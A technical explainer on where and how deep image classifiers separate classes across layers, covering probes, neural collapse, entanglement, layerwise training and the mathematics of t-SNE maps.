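Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks that others had trained on the full ImageNet dataset. Most had no tunnel, and the two versions of ResNet-50 had a weak one. Their revised hypothesis is that the extractor gets longer as the training data become more diverse, until it takes up the whole network.

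They also object to using the probe's accuracy on familiar images to locate the tunnel. In the 17-layer network with small images, that accuracy reached 95% of its final value at layer 14, five layers after accuracy on unfamiliar images had started to fall. So the two signs of a tunnel, a flat curve on familiar data and a falling one on unfamiliar data, can start at different layers.

The two groups got conflicting results when they swapped tunnels between tasks. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. When they combined the extractor from the first stage with the tunnel from the second, accuracy on the first five classes stayed at about 92%. This suggested that the tunnel compresses any set of classes in the same way. Harun and colleagues did the same with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy on the first set fell from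 64% to 38% with small images and from 74% to 54% with large ones, so the later layers in that network had learned something specific to their task.

The most recent evidence comes from pretrained vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with a transformer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted nearly 90,000 probes to 15 such models on 18 datasets. They probed several points inside each layer as well as its output. The best layer to probe was most often the final one, but it moved earlier as the images became less like ordinary photographs. When they trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones, the best layer also moved earlier as the corruption became more severe. With DINOv2, the best probing point beat the final output by only 0.1 percentage points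 on CIFAR-10 but by 8.4 points on Quickdraw, a collection of sketches.

### Overlap that lasts until the end

Measures based on near neighbours give a third profile. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, passed 90,000 ImageNet training images from 300 classes through ResNet-152 and computed the neighbourhood hit with 30 neighbours at a series of layers. It was only 0.10 at layer 142, then rose to 0.72 over the few remaining layers. In five other networks from the ResNet and VGG families, it also stayed flat over a long stretch of layers and then rose steeply near the output.

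The fraction of neighbours with the right class was flat before layer 142, but at 0.10 it was already 30 times the chance level, which is 0.003 for 300 equal classes. The neighbours also kept changing, but slowly. In the middle of the network, it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half of them.

Doimo and colleagues also looked for density peaks, which are regions where many images lie close together. The pixel data had two main peaks, which roughly corresponded to light and dark images, a grouping irrelevant to the classes. By layer 34 there was only one peak. At layer 97 there were two again, and later layers split them further in an order that followed ImageNet's category hierarchy, with broad groups first. Peaks for single classes emerged only near the output.

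Majhi found that classes separate in the late layers, using the overlap measure described earlier, which is about 1 for shuffled labels and close to 0 for well-separated classes. The study (September 2026) covers 111 trained networks and 52,650 measurements, each of one pair of classes at one layer and one point in training. About 10,000 of these are repeats, because Majhi measured the last stage of each residual network twice.

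ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 has a first convolutional layer followed by three stages of 18 layers. On held-out images, the average overlap across the 45 pairs of classes was:

| Part of the network | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| First layer | 0.72 |
| After stage 1 | 0.63 |
| After stage 2 | 0.57 |
| After stage 3 | 0.18 |

The first two stages each reduced the overlap by about a tenth, and the third reduced it by more than two thirds. Cats and dogs were hard to separate. Their clouds were indistinguishable from randomly labelled ones through stage 1 and still had an overlap of 0.53 after stage 3. In a similar network trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes, the average overlap fell from 0.79 in the first layer to 0.06 in the last stage. These measurements don't show whether the drop within stage 3 is sudden or spread over its 18 layers.

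Majhi used PCA to reduce every layer to five dimensions before measuring overlap. Classes that overlap after this projection may still be separate in the full space, so the separation in stage 3 is more certain than the lack of separation in the early layers. The same pattern across layers appeared with three, four and six dimensions.

Majhi also followed five copies of ResNet-20 through 80 epochs of training. The average overlap in the last stage fell from 0.78 to 0.16, but in the first layer it fell only from 0.76 to 0.73. Of 12,375 paired tests between successive checkpoints, 2,707 showed a significant change, and 1,728 of those changes came within the first eight epochs. Three quarters of the significant changes were decreases in overlap.

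Without the correction for scale, the same tests gave 5,633 significant changes, including the misleading first-epoch increases in overlap described earlier. The uncorrected statistic also failed late in training. Between epochs 50 and 60, it changed significantly in the first layer in all 225 tests, although the corrected overlap there was steady at about 0.74. The activations were shrinking because of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training.

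Correcting for scale is not always enough. Majhi ran the same tests with three statistics based on averages, such as the distance between class means relative to the spread within classes. These statistics respond when class means drift, so they changed at almost every step and in both directions, even in the first layer. The share of near neighbours from the other class gave much the same timeline as the overlap measure. These two measures are quite different, so their agreement makes it more likely that the early drop in the last stage is real.

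In a comparison of 96 of the networks, random cropping and flipping lowered the average overlap in the last stage from 0.23 to 0.17. Going from 20 to 56 layers did not lower overlap for any pair of classes. Weight decay raised it slightly for 32 of the 45 pairs, yet improved test accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. A network can therefore classify more accurately without its class clouds overlapping less relative to chance.

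### Hidden layers that stay entangled

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, had already found that training may not pull classes apart in the middle of a network at all. Their measure imagines choosing a random neighbour for each image, with closer images more likely to be chosen:

entanglement = −(1/n) Σᵢ log (probability that the neighbour of image i shares its class)

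The probability of choosing image j is proportional to exp(−d²/T), where d is its distance from image i. The temperature T controls how much distant images count, and Frosst and colleagues use the value of T that gives the lowest entanglement.

When a residual network was trained on CIFAR-10, average entanglement fell only in the last block. In the first three blocks, it stayed about constant or rose. Within the last block, entanglement fell in every layer at first, then rose again in all but the final layer. Frosst and colleagues suggest that the lower layers learn to detect features that several classes share. A wheel detector, for example, helps the network recognise both cars and trucks, but it also makes their representations more alike. On MNIST, where the classes are easier to separate from the pixels, entanglement fell in every layer.

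They then trained networks with a reward for keeping the hidden layers entangled. Average test accuracy rose from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.25% to 91.06% on Fashion-MNIST. The gains are small, and the networks had none of the usual protections against overfitting, so this is modest evidence that entanglement helps. It is better evidence that entangled hidden layers don't reduce accuracy, as long as the last layer can separate the classes.

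These are changes over training time within one layer. They do not mean that each layer is more entangled than the one before it.

### Random labels

A network can also separate classes when the labels are random. Majhi's ResNet-20 with random CIFAR-10 labels memorised nearly all of them. Its overlap was 1.02 in the first layer, 1.01 in the first stage and 0.99 in the second. In the last stage it was 0.26, not far from the 0.16 of the ResNet-20 networks with real labels. All of the separation happened in the last stage, and only for the images that the network had memorised.

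Class separation in the late layers can partly reflect memorisation when it is measured on training images. *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models* (2019) tests for this by comparing how much each layer improves separation on training images and on validation images. In all three cases studied (networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 with random labels), some of the fully connected layers near the output improved separation significantly more on the training images than on the validation images.

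This affects the profiles above from He and Su, Doimo and colleagues, and Frosst and colleagues, which all relied mainly on training images. Majhi's ResNet-56 result avoids the problem because it comes from held-out CIFAR-10 images. Some late separation is clearly real, but measurements on training images overestimate its size.

### How one network can have three profiles

A single sequence of layers can be consistent with all three conclusions, although they look incompatible. Suppose each layer of a network has 512 neurons, and two classes form round Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The distance between the class means is 1 at the input and doubles at each layer.

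| Layer | Distance between means | Fuzziness | Accuracy of the best flat boundary | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 69.1% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 84.1% | 0.002 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 97.7% | 0.008 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.063 | 99.997% | 0.03 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.016 | nearly 100% | 0.11 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.004 | nearly 100% | 0.29 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.001 | nearly 100% | 0.55 |

Fuzziness falls by a factor of four at every layer, so by this measure every layer makes equal progress. A probe passes 95% of its final accuracy at layer 2, so layers 3 to 6 would count as a tunnel. The silhouette score is close to zero until layer 3, and almost half of its total rise happens in the last layer, which, taken alone, would suggest that the classes separate late.

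The choice of axis has a similar effect. The fuzziness in the table falls along a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis three quarters of the drop appears in the first layer and the rest of the curve looks flat.

Real networks have complications that the table leaves out. In the middle of ResNet-152, Doimo and colleagues found that a few very plain images, such as a blob on a uniform background, were near neighbours of many others. One was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images, but could share a class with at most 299 of them. Such images lower the neighbourhood hit even if a flat boundary could separate the classes. A probe, however, can give little weight to whatever makes them near neighbours of so many images.

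*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares a probe with density-based clusters on ResNet-152. For the simple division into animals and objects, the probe's accuracy levels off at about layer 124, so it can't show whether the points' arrangement is still changing in later layers. Tunnels look inactive for the same reason.

The measure doesn't explain every difference between the studies. He and Su got their clearest results from small fully connected networks trained on a thousand images, Masarczyk and colleagues from VGG networks on CIFAR-10, and Doimo and colleagues from ImageNet classifiers. Three hundred ImageNet classes are harder to tell apart than ten classes of clothing, and Masarczyk and colleagues found that the extractor gets longer with more classes. The unit of depth also varies, since a "layer" can be a single convolution, a residual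 block or a whole stage of 18 layers.

Training settings can also change how much each layer contributes to class separation in the same network design. *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) measures how much each layer reduces the ratio of within-class to between-class variation. With strong nonlinearity and little randomness in training, the deeper layers reduced the ratio more than the early ones. Adding randomness, through the learning rate, the batch size or dropout (which switches off random neurons during training), shifted the reduction towards the early layers, and with enough randomness they reduced the ratio more than the deep ones. Between these two cases, the layers contribute equally. He and Su chose the learning rate that fitted their law best, so they may have selected the amount of randomness that balances the layers.

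I don't expect a single curve to describe every classifier. It is reasonable to say that separation happens early when measured by a linear probe in a VGG network on CIFAR-10, and late when measured by which images are near neighbours in a deep ImageNet network. Equal progress at each layer is well supported for the fuzziness of training images in small fully connected networks, but holds only approximately elsewhere.

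### Transformers and untrained networks

In later layers, separation can decrease by one measure while increasing by others. In a small vision transformer that Majhi trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the average overlap fell to 0.31 at the sixth block and then rose to 0.39 just before the class scores. But over the same layers, the share of near neighbours from the other class fell from 0.13 to 0.09, and the class means moved further apart relative to the spread within classes.

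A larger vision transformer pretrained on other images did not show this reversal. Its overlap fell from 0.68 at the third block to 0.53, 0.14 and 0.13, and then stayed there. The overlap also fell steadily across the blocks before the model had any training on CIFAR-10. Majhi attributes the reversal to too little training data rather than to the transformer design. The pretrained model shows that transformers can separate classes steadily, but it also differed in size and training settings, so the comparison can't show that the data was the cause.

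Depth without training added no class separation in a ResNet-20. The average overlap between CIFAR-10 classes was 0.742 in the raw pixels and 0.744 in the network with random starting weights. The random layers passed on whatever class information the pixels contained.

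## Why training pulls the classes apart

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, the average of −log p that linear probes also minimise. With the softmax formula for p, the loss of one image of class c is

log(1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − z_c))

where the sum runs over every class j other than c. Only the gaps between the correct score and the other scores matter. The scores are weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so the loss is small only when flat boundaries leave the image far on the correct side. No term depends on how one cat differs from another.

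The cross-entropy loss never reaches zero. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the correct class's logit and the other gives a loss of 0.127, a gap of 4 gives 0.018 and a gap of 8 gives 0.0003. Training therefore keeps widening the gaps even after the network classifies every training image correctly.

### Why differences within a class shrink

Suppose two cat pictures have gaps of 1 and 7. Their losses are 0.313 and 0.001, which average 0.157. If both had the mean gap of 4, the average loss would be 0.018. Because the loss is convex, the loss at the mean of a class's activation vectors is never higher than the average loss over the class, as long as the last layer's weights stay fixed. If a network could put its activation vectors anywhere, moving every cat picture's vector to the mean of the cat vectors would never increase the loss.

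A real network can't choose its activation vectors freely, because it has to compute them all from pixels with the same weights. The unconstrained features model is an idealisation that treats the last activation vectors as free variables. In *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) note that almost all theoretical work on the subject uses this model, although it ignores both the input images and the earlier layers.

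The smallest gaps between classes contribute most of the loss, so for scores of a given overall size, the loss is lowest when all the gaps are equal.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that real networks approach this arrangement, and named it neural collapse. They studied the phase of training after the network has fitted practically all its training images. Let μ_c be the mean activation vector of class c in the layer before the class scores, μ the overall mean, and C the number of classes. Neural collapse has four properties:

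- NC1: each activation vector approaches its class mean, so the within-class variation goes to zero.
- NC2: the vectors μ_c − μ approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
- NC3: the last layer's list of weights for each class approaches the direction of μ_c − μ.
- NC4: the network's choice of class approaches a simple rule, which is to pick the class with the nearest mean.

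The arrangement in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame. Its cosine follows from the C vectors adding up to zero. If they all have length 1 and every pair has cosine q, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)q, which is zero only when q = −1/(C − 1). The angle between any two vectors is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.

Papyan and colleagues proved that the first two properties imply the other two. When each class is a single point and the points are evenly spaced, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to μ_c − μ. Each class's score is then a dot product with that class's mean, and when the means have equal lengths, the class with the nearest mean gets the highest score.

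Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks of three designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets with cross-entropy and weight decay. For each of the 21 combinations of design and dataset, they kept the learning rate with the lowest final test error. They measured NC1 as separation fuzziness divided by the number of classes, and it kept falling long after the training error reached zero. Over the same period, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations, and the median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. Accuracy fell in the other three, with the largest drop for DenseNet on ImageNet, from 65.0% to 62.4%.

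### Where collapse is incomplete

The convexity argument applies only to the images used to compute the training loss. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 collapses on CIFAR-10 training images but not on test images. In several settings, more collapse on the training images coincided with worse test performance. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* cites measurements of deep networks in which the classes did not shrink to single points.

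Depth can also favour an arrangement other than collapse. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) added linear layers after the free activation vectors of the idealised model and left out weight decay. With one linear layer, collapse is the only stable outcome. With three layers and at least four classes, or two layers and at least six classes, collapse is still a local optimum but no longer the best one.

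A weight matrix of fixed size can stretch a few directions more than it can stretch many, and this advantage multiplies from layer to layer. Collapse with ten classes uses nine directions. With L linear layers, an arrangement that uses only r directions equally can produce scores (9/r)^(L/2) times as large, or about 20 times as large when r = 2 and L = 4. Larger scores mean a lower loss, even though the classes are separated by smaller angles. In the limit of infinite depth, and under some symmetry conditions, the best arrangement places the class means at the corners of a regular polygon. For ten classes, neighbouring means are then 36° apart, compared with 96° under collapse.

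Garrod and colleagues also explain why collapse is still common. They prove that random starting weights in a sufficiently wide network push early training towards collapse. Their model has only linear layers after the free activations, so it can't be used to predict which effect is stronger in a given convolutional network.

A class can also collapse by the usual measure while becoming more variable by another. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto (2026) trained perceptrons with six hidden layers of 4,096 neurons. For each class and layer, they calculated how strongly every pair of neurons correlates across the class's training images. They treated these correlations as links, kept the strongest set that connects all the neurons without forming a loop, and summarized the class by the sorted strengths of those links. To measure variability, they split a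 class's images into two random halves and compared the summaries of the halves.

In the last hidden layer on CIFAR-10, NC1 fell from 21.3 before training to 0.034 at the end, but the difference between the halves grew 61-fold. On Fashion-MNIST, NC1 fell from 2.85 to 0.002 and the difference grew 242-fold. These results are compatible because the topological measure is based on correlations, which stay the same even if a class cloud shrinks to a thousandth of its width. NC1 measures the size of the remaining differences within a class, while the topological measure compares their pattern between the two halves.

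Part of the increase comes from neurons that output zero for every image in a class. Their correlations are undefined, so Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto set those correlations to zero. By the end of training, 24% to 56% of the layer's neurons were silent in this way for an average class, depending on the dataset. Among neurons that were silent for fewer than a fifth of the classes, the increase on CIFAR-10 was still 47-fold. Each run used one random split. All the networks were perceptrons with rectifiers and a squared-error loss, so it is unknown whether convolutional classifiers show the same increase.

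### Moving the means and shrinking the spread

Separating the classes helps reduce the loss, but the loss doesn't specify how a layer should do it. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) isolates two operations, one that moves class means apart and one that shrinks the spread within classes.

The first needs only a rectifier. Suppose two classes both have mean 0 along some direction, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 3. No linear layer can separate their means. The average of max(0, u) is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, when u is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The rectifier therefore turns the difference in spread into a difference in means, which are now about 0.4 and 1.2.

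Zarka and colleagues pair each filter with its negative so that the rectifier doesn't lose information. The original value can be recovered as u = max(0, u) − max(0, −u). Any linear classifier that worked before this step can therefore be rewritten to work after it, so the best linear classifier can't get worse. They also prove that the step can't lower the Fisher ratio, which is between-class variation divided by within-class variation, so higher is better.

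The second operation, soft thresholding, moves every number towards zero by a fixed amount λ and sets numbers smaller than λ to zero:

sign(u) · max(|u| − λ, 0)

Soft thresholding with λ = 1 turns the numbers 5, 0.4 and −0.7 into 4, 0 and 0. This helps separate classes when a few large numbers identify each class and the differences within it are spread over many small ones. Thresholding then removes most of the spread and moves the class means only a little. Zarka and colleagues prove bounds on both effects for classes made up of Gaussian clumps whose centres have few large coefficients, but the bounds aren't tight enough to prove that the Fisher ratio rises.

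Which operation matters more depends on the images. In a network with one hidden layer, soft thresholding cut the error on MNIST from 7.4% to 1.4%, about as low as with the alternatives. The digits are centred, so their class means already differ. CIFAR-10 objects can appear anywhere in the picture, so the average image of each class is nearly a uniform colour. Soft thresholding left an error of 34.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 28.1% for the absolute value, which moves class means apart, as a pair of rectifiers does. A rectifier with a threshold, max(0, u − λ), can do some of both and reached 26.5%.

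Zarka and colleagues then built deeper networks from these parts. The networks' spatial filters are wavelets, fixed patterns that respond to edges and ripples of a given size and direction. Training adjusts only the final classifier and how the network combines the filters' outputs at each position.

| Network | CIFAR-10 error | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wavelets and rectifiers | 27.7% | 73.0% |
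| Learned combinations of filter outputs | 12.8% | 42.3% |
| The same, plus soft thresholding | 8.0% | 31.4% |
| The same, with thresholded rectifiers instead | 7.6% | 29.7% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) or ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 8.8% | 30.2% |

In the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network with thresholded rectifiers, the Fisher ratio rose from 1.8 at the input to 11 after the first layer and 40 after the last. Nearly all of the increase after the first layer came at the thresholding steps. The ratio fell from 13 to 11 at one of the other steps because that step also reduced the number of channels.

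The two operations are enough to match a small residual network. An ordinary convolutional layer can perform both, since a rectifier with a negative bias is a thresholded rectifier. But the proofs assume paired filters or idealised classes, and they don't show that a normally trained network separates its classes this way.

### How the layers share the work

The loss depends only on the final scores, so it doesn't specify how much each layer should contribute. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) found that different parts of collapse happen at different depths. Almost all the reduction in within-class variance took place in the shallower layers, but the angles between class means kept widening through the whole network. On harder datasets, collapse took more of the layers. These measurements are from training images.

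A single layer could do the same job as a purely linear network, but training still divides the calculation among the layers, and theorists can work out each layer's share exactly. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a certain difference between the weight matrices of neighbouring layers constant. If the weights start small, this difference stays small, and neighbouring layers end up stretching their inputs by nearly the same amounts.

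*The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* proves that with C classes and suitable data and starting weights, training changes each hidden layer's weight matrix in at most 2C directions. In all other directions, the layer still multiplies its input by the small starting value ε, or by less if there is weight decay. Differences between images of the same class lie mostly in these other directions, so they shrink at every layer.

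Wang and colleagues derive a rate for this. With n training images per class and L layers, each layer multiplies the ratio of total within-class variance to total between-class variance by about ε²/n^(1/L). For 1,000 images per class, six layers and ε = 0.3, the ratio falls about 35-fold at each layer. They also prove that the angles between class means have a lower bound that rises linearly with depth.

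The theorem assumes a squared-error loss, nearly perpendicular inputs and at least as many input dimensions as training images. It doesn't cover CIFAR-10, which has far more training images than dimensions. Wang and colleagues argue that the theory still applies to the later layers of a nonlinear network, once the early layers have made the classes linearly separable. When they replaced the last five layers of an eight-layer perceptron with linear ones, the new layers compressed CIFAR-10 classes much as the original layers had. This supports the theory for the late layers of perceptrons, but the experiment didn't test convolutional layers.

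The theorem also doesn't fully explain He and Su's equi-separation law, although both describe a constant factor per layer. If the inputs are exactly perpendicular and equally long, differences within a class are perpendicular to the differences between class means. Separation fuzziness would then already be 0 at the input because it excludes such within-class differences, whereas the theorem's ratio includes them and can therefore fall.

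A result from October 2026 derives the rate without assuming properties of the trained weights. Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, also find that the variance ratio falls by the same factor at every layer. For wide networks with L hidden layers of N neurons each, the fraction left after the last layer is

exp(−W₀(m τ e^(Cτ))), with τ = L/N

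where m is a constant that depends on the data and the scale of the weights, and W₀ is the Lambert function, the inverse of x·eˣ. Depth and width matter only through their ratio. For example, with five classes and m = 100, 16 layers of 256 neurons leave about a fifth of the initial ratio, and so do 32 layers of 512. With 32 layers of 256, about a tenth is left.

Gawade and colleagues calculate the most probable similarities between activation vectors, given the training data and a Gaussian distribution over possible weights, rather than following gradient descent step by step. Their formula also requires that swapping two images of a class, or two whole classes, leaves the pattern of input similarities unchanged, so cats would have to be as similar to trucks as they are to dogs. Linear networks trained with noisy gradient descent on artificial data matched the predicted factor only after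 a slower decrease in the first layers. The law doesn't cover rectifiers or convolutions.

### Friction and noise

*Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* includes nonlinear networks, but uses an analogy instead of a derivation. It compares the network to a row of blocks connected by springs, with one end fixed and a force pulling the other towards a target. The stretch of each spring stands for how much one layer reduces the logarithm of the variance ratio, friction under the blocks stands for nonlinearity, and random shaking stands for noise in training.

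Without friction or shaking, all the springs stretch equally. With friction, each block absorbs part of the pull before it reaches the next one, so the springs nearest the pulled end, which represent the deep layers, stretch most. Each spring is longer than its neighbour on the fixed side by μ/k, where μ is now the friction and k the spring stiffness. In a row of eight springs with an average stretch of 1 and μ/k = 0.1, the stretches range from 0.65 to 1.35.

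Shaking reduces the effect of friction. The theory also assumes that friction is stronger against backward than forward movement, because noise builds up as activations pass through the network. With enough shaking, the difference between neighbouring springs approaches (μ_forward − μ_backward)/2k. This is negative, so the early springs stretch most. The model reproduces the shift towards early layers that the same researchers saw in real networks.

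In the MNIST experiments, test accuracy was highest when the layers contributed about equally. Noise had the same effects in a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, so this theory has some direct support in convolutional networks. However, it assumes that the inner layers are alike, which isn't true of a VGG network, where the grids shrink and the number of filters grows with depth.

### Should every layer separate the classes as much as it can?

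Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2019), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, tested whether every layer, not only the last, should make the classes as linearly separable as possible. They trained convolutional networks one layer at a time. They put a linear classifier on top of the first layer, trained the two together, froze the layer, and repeated this with the next one. In other versions, they placed one or two extra convolutional layers between the new layer and the linear classifier. The new layer's output then had to be a good input for a small network, but not necessarily for a linear classifier.

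One experiment compared the methods in five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, using linear probes on test images to measure how separable the classes were at each layer. Training each layer directly for linear separability gave the fastest gains in the early layers, but later layers added little. With extra layers between the layer being trained and the classifier, separability rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

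Final accuracy followed the same order:

| Extra layers during training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.3% | 58.1% |
| 1 | 90.4% | 65.7% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 69.7% |

The versions with extra layers also differed in using batch normalisation and in keeping the last set of extra layers in the finished network. The probe results are better evidence that early separability can have a downside, because the probed networks had matching layer sizes.

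Belilovsky and colleagues also trained VGG-11 one layer at a time, with two extra layers before the classifier for most of its convolutional layers. It reached 67.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 67.9% when they trained all its layers together, so training the layers together is not essential, at least in this network. The simplest method, which trains each layer for a linear classifier alone, is probably weaker because that classifier can't use features that become informative only after further processing, so training does nothing to preserve them. This explanation fits Frosst and colleagues' finding that entangled hidden layers can slightly improve accuracy.

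## How t-SNE turns a layer's activations into a map

Most of the measures so far need class labels and give one number per layer. A t-SNE map gives every image its own point, so it can also show two groups within one class, or a single cat image among the dog images. When it reduces thousands of dimensions to two, t-SNE mainly preserves which images are near neighbours in the layer.

### From images to coloured points

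Making a map of one layer usually takes six steps:

1. Choose a set of images, preferably held-out ones.
2. Pass them through the trained network and record one layer's output for each image.
3. Flatten each output into an activation vector.
4. Reduce the vectors to about 50 numbers each with PCA. Some researchers skip this step.
5. Run t-SNE, which gives each image two coordinates.
6. Draw the points and colour them by class.

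For the next layer, researchers repeat steps 2 to 6 with the same images. Rauber and colleagues used 2,000 random test images per dataset, because more points would have made the plots hard to read. *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024) also uses 2,000 test images per layer. With 2,000 images and a layer of 4,096 neurons, t-SNE reduces about 8.2 million activations to 4,000 coordinates.

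PCA is a preprocessing step separate from t-SNE. The documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library, recommends it for data with very many dimensions because it removes some noise and makes the distances faster to compute. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008), which introduced t-SNE, used PCA to reduce all its data to 30 dimensions and reported that this doesn't severely distort the distances. That is plausible when the activations vary little along the discarded directions, since those directions then contribute little to any distance. A linear probe could still use them to tell classes apart, but they would have had little effect on the t-SNE map even without PCA. PCA is more likely to distort the distances in a wide early layer, where thousands of discarded directions can add up to a large part of the distance between two images.

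*Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (Hoyt and Owen, 2021) gives another reason for the PCA step. Layers differ greatly in size, and reducing them all to 50 dimensions gives t-SNE more similar starting points, which makes the maps easier to compare. Hoyt and Owen made an exception only for a network's final output, which has just ten numbers per image.

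*Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms* (Van der Maaten, 2014) applied these steps to a network with three convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10. The last convolutional layer gave 1,024 numbers per image, which PCA reduced to 50 and t-SNE then reduced to two. Trucks and ships formed clearly separate groups in the map, and the other classes were reasonably well separated. Van der Maaten then classified each test image by its 11 nearest training images in the map. This method misclassified 24.7% of the test images, compared with 18.7% for the network itself, so the two coordinates kept most of the information about the class.

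### What the labels do

The first five steps don't use the labels, unless a researcher uses them to choose equal numbers of images per class. Shuffling the labels after t-SNE had finished would change the points' colours but not their positions. So when points of one colour form a group, it can't be because t-SNE used their labels to place them together.

Van der Maaten points out that the network learned from the labels, so its activations already contain information about them. For example, Majhi's network memorised random labels, and a map of the training images with those labels could show neat groups for meaningless classes.

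t-SNE can place images of the same class closer together than they were in the original data, even though it doesn't use labels. Van der Maaten and Hinton made a map of 6,000 handwritten digits and classified each digit by its nearest neighbour. The error was 5.75% with the original pixels and 5.13% with the two map coordinates, a difference of about 37 digits. Their variant of t-SNE also used the other 54,000 digits in the training set, which may explain the improvement. Whatever the reason, nearest-neighbour accuracy can be higher in a map than in the original space.

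### Neighbour probabilities

t-SNE first converts the distances between activation vectors into probabilities. Imagine choosing a random neighbour for image i, with nearer images more likely. The probability of choosing image j is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where xᵢ is the activation vector of image i and the sum runs over every image k other than i. An image can't be its own neighbour, so p(i|i) is 0. The bandwidth σᵢ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. Frosst and colleagues' entanglement measure uses the same kind of random neighbour, but with one temperature for all images instead of a separate bandwidth for each.

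For example, suppose a layer places four images along a line, with A at 0, B at −1, C at −2 and D at 3. The squared distances from A to the other three are 1, 4 and 9. With 2σ² = 1, the exponentials are 0.3679, 0.0183 and 0.0001, which add up to 0.3863. Dividing each by this sum gives the probabilities in the third column.

| Neighbour of A | Squared distance | Probability if 2σ² = 1 | Probability if 2σ² = 2.67 |
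|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.952 | 0.73 |
| C | 4 | 0.047 | 0.24 |
| D | 9 | 0.0003 | 0.04 |
| Perplexity | | 1.2 | 2.0 |

D is only three times as far from A as B is, but with the smaller bandwidth, B is about 3,000 times as likely as D to be chosen as A's neighbour.

The user doesn't set the bandwidths directly. Instead, the user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each image:

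perplexity = 2^H, with H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. If k neighbours are equally likely and all others have probability 0, the perplexity is k. In the example with 2σ² = 1, the three terms of H are 0.067, 0.209 and 0.004. They add up to 0.279, so the perplexity is 2 to the power 0.279, or about 1.2, and A has little more than one effective neighbour.

The program tries a wider bandwidth, recalculates the perplexity, and adjusts the bandwidth up or down until the perplexity is 2. For A, this happens at 2σ² ≈ 2.67. The program repeats the search for every image, so bandwidths are small where images lie close together and large where they are far apart. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values for the perplexity, and most software defaults to 30.

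The exact probabilities seem to matter less than which images are neighbours. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, replaced the Gaussian probabilities for MNIST with equal weights for each image's 15 nearest neighbours, and the map hardly changed. A t-SNE map is therefore more closely related to the neighbourhood hit than to the accuracy of a linear probe.

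### Making the probabilities symmetric

The two probabilities for a pair of images usually differ. In the example, D is an unlikely neighbour of A, but A is the nearest image to D. At the same perplexity of 1.2, D's bandwidth is wider, with 2σ² at about 2.3, and the probability of choosing A as D's neighbour is 0.95. t-SNE combines the two into one similarity per pair:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

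where n is the number of images. For A and D this gives (0.0003 + 0.95) / 8, or about 0.12. Over all ordered pairs, the similarities add up to 1.

Van der Maaten and Hinton rejected the simpler method of using one bandwidth for all images and dividing by the sum over all pairs because of outliers. With 2σ² = 1 for every image, D's similarities would add up to less than 0.0001, so its position in the map would have almost no effect on the result. With the formula above, each image's similarities add up to at least 1/(2n), which is 0.125 here.

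### The crowding problem

t-SNE also needs a similarity for pairs of points in the map. Its predecessor, stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), used a Gaussian there too, which causes what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. A plane has too little room for the points that are moderately far from each other in a high-dimensional space.

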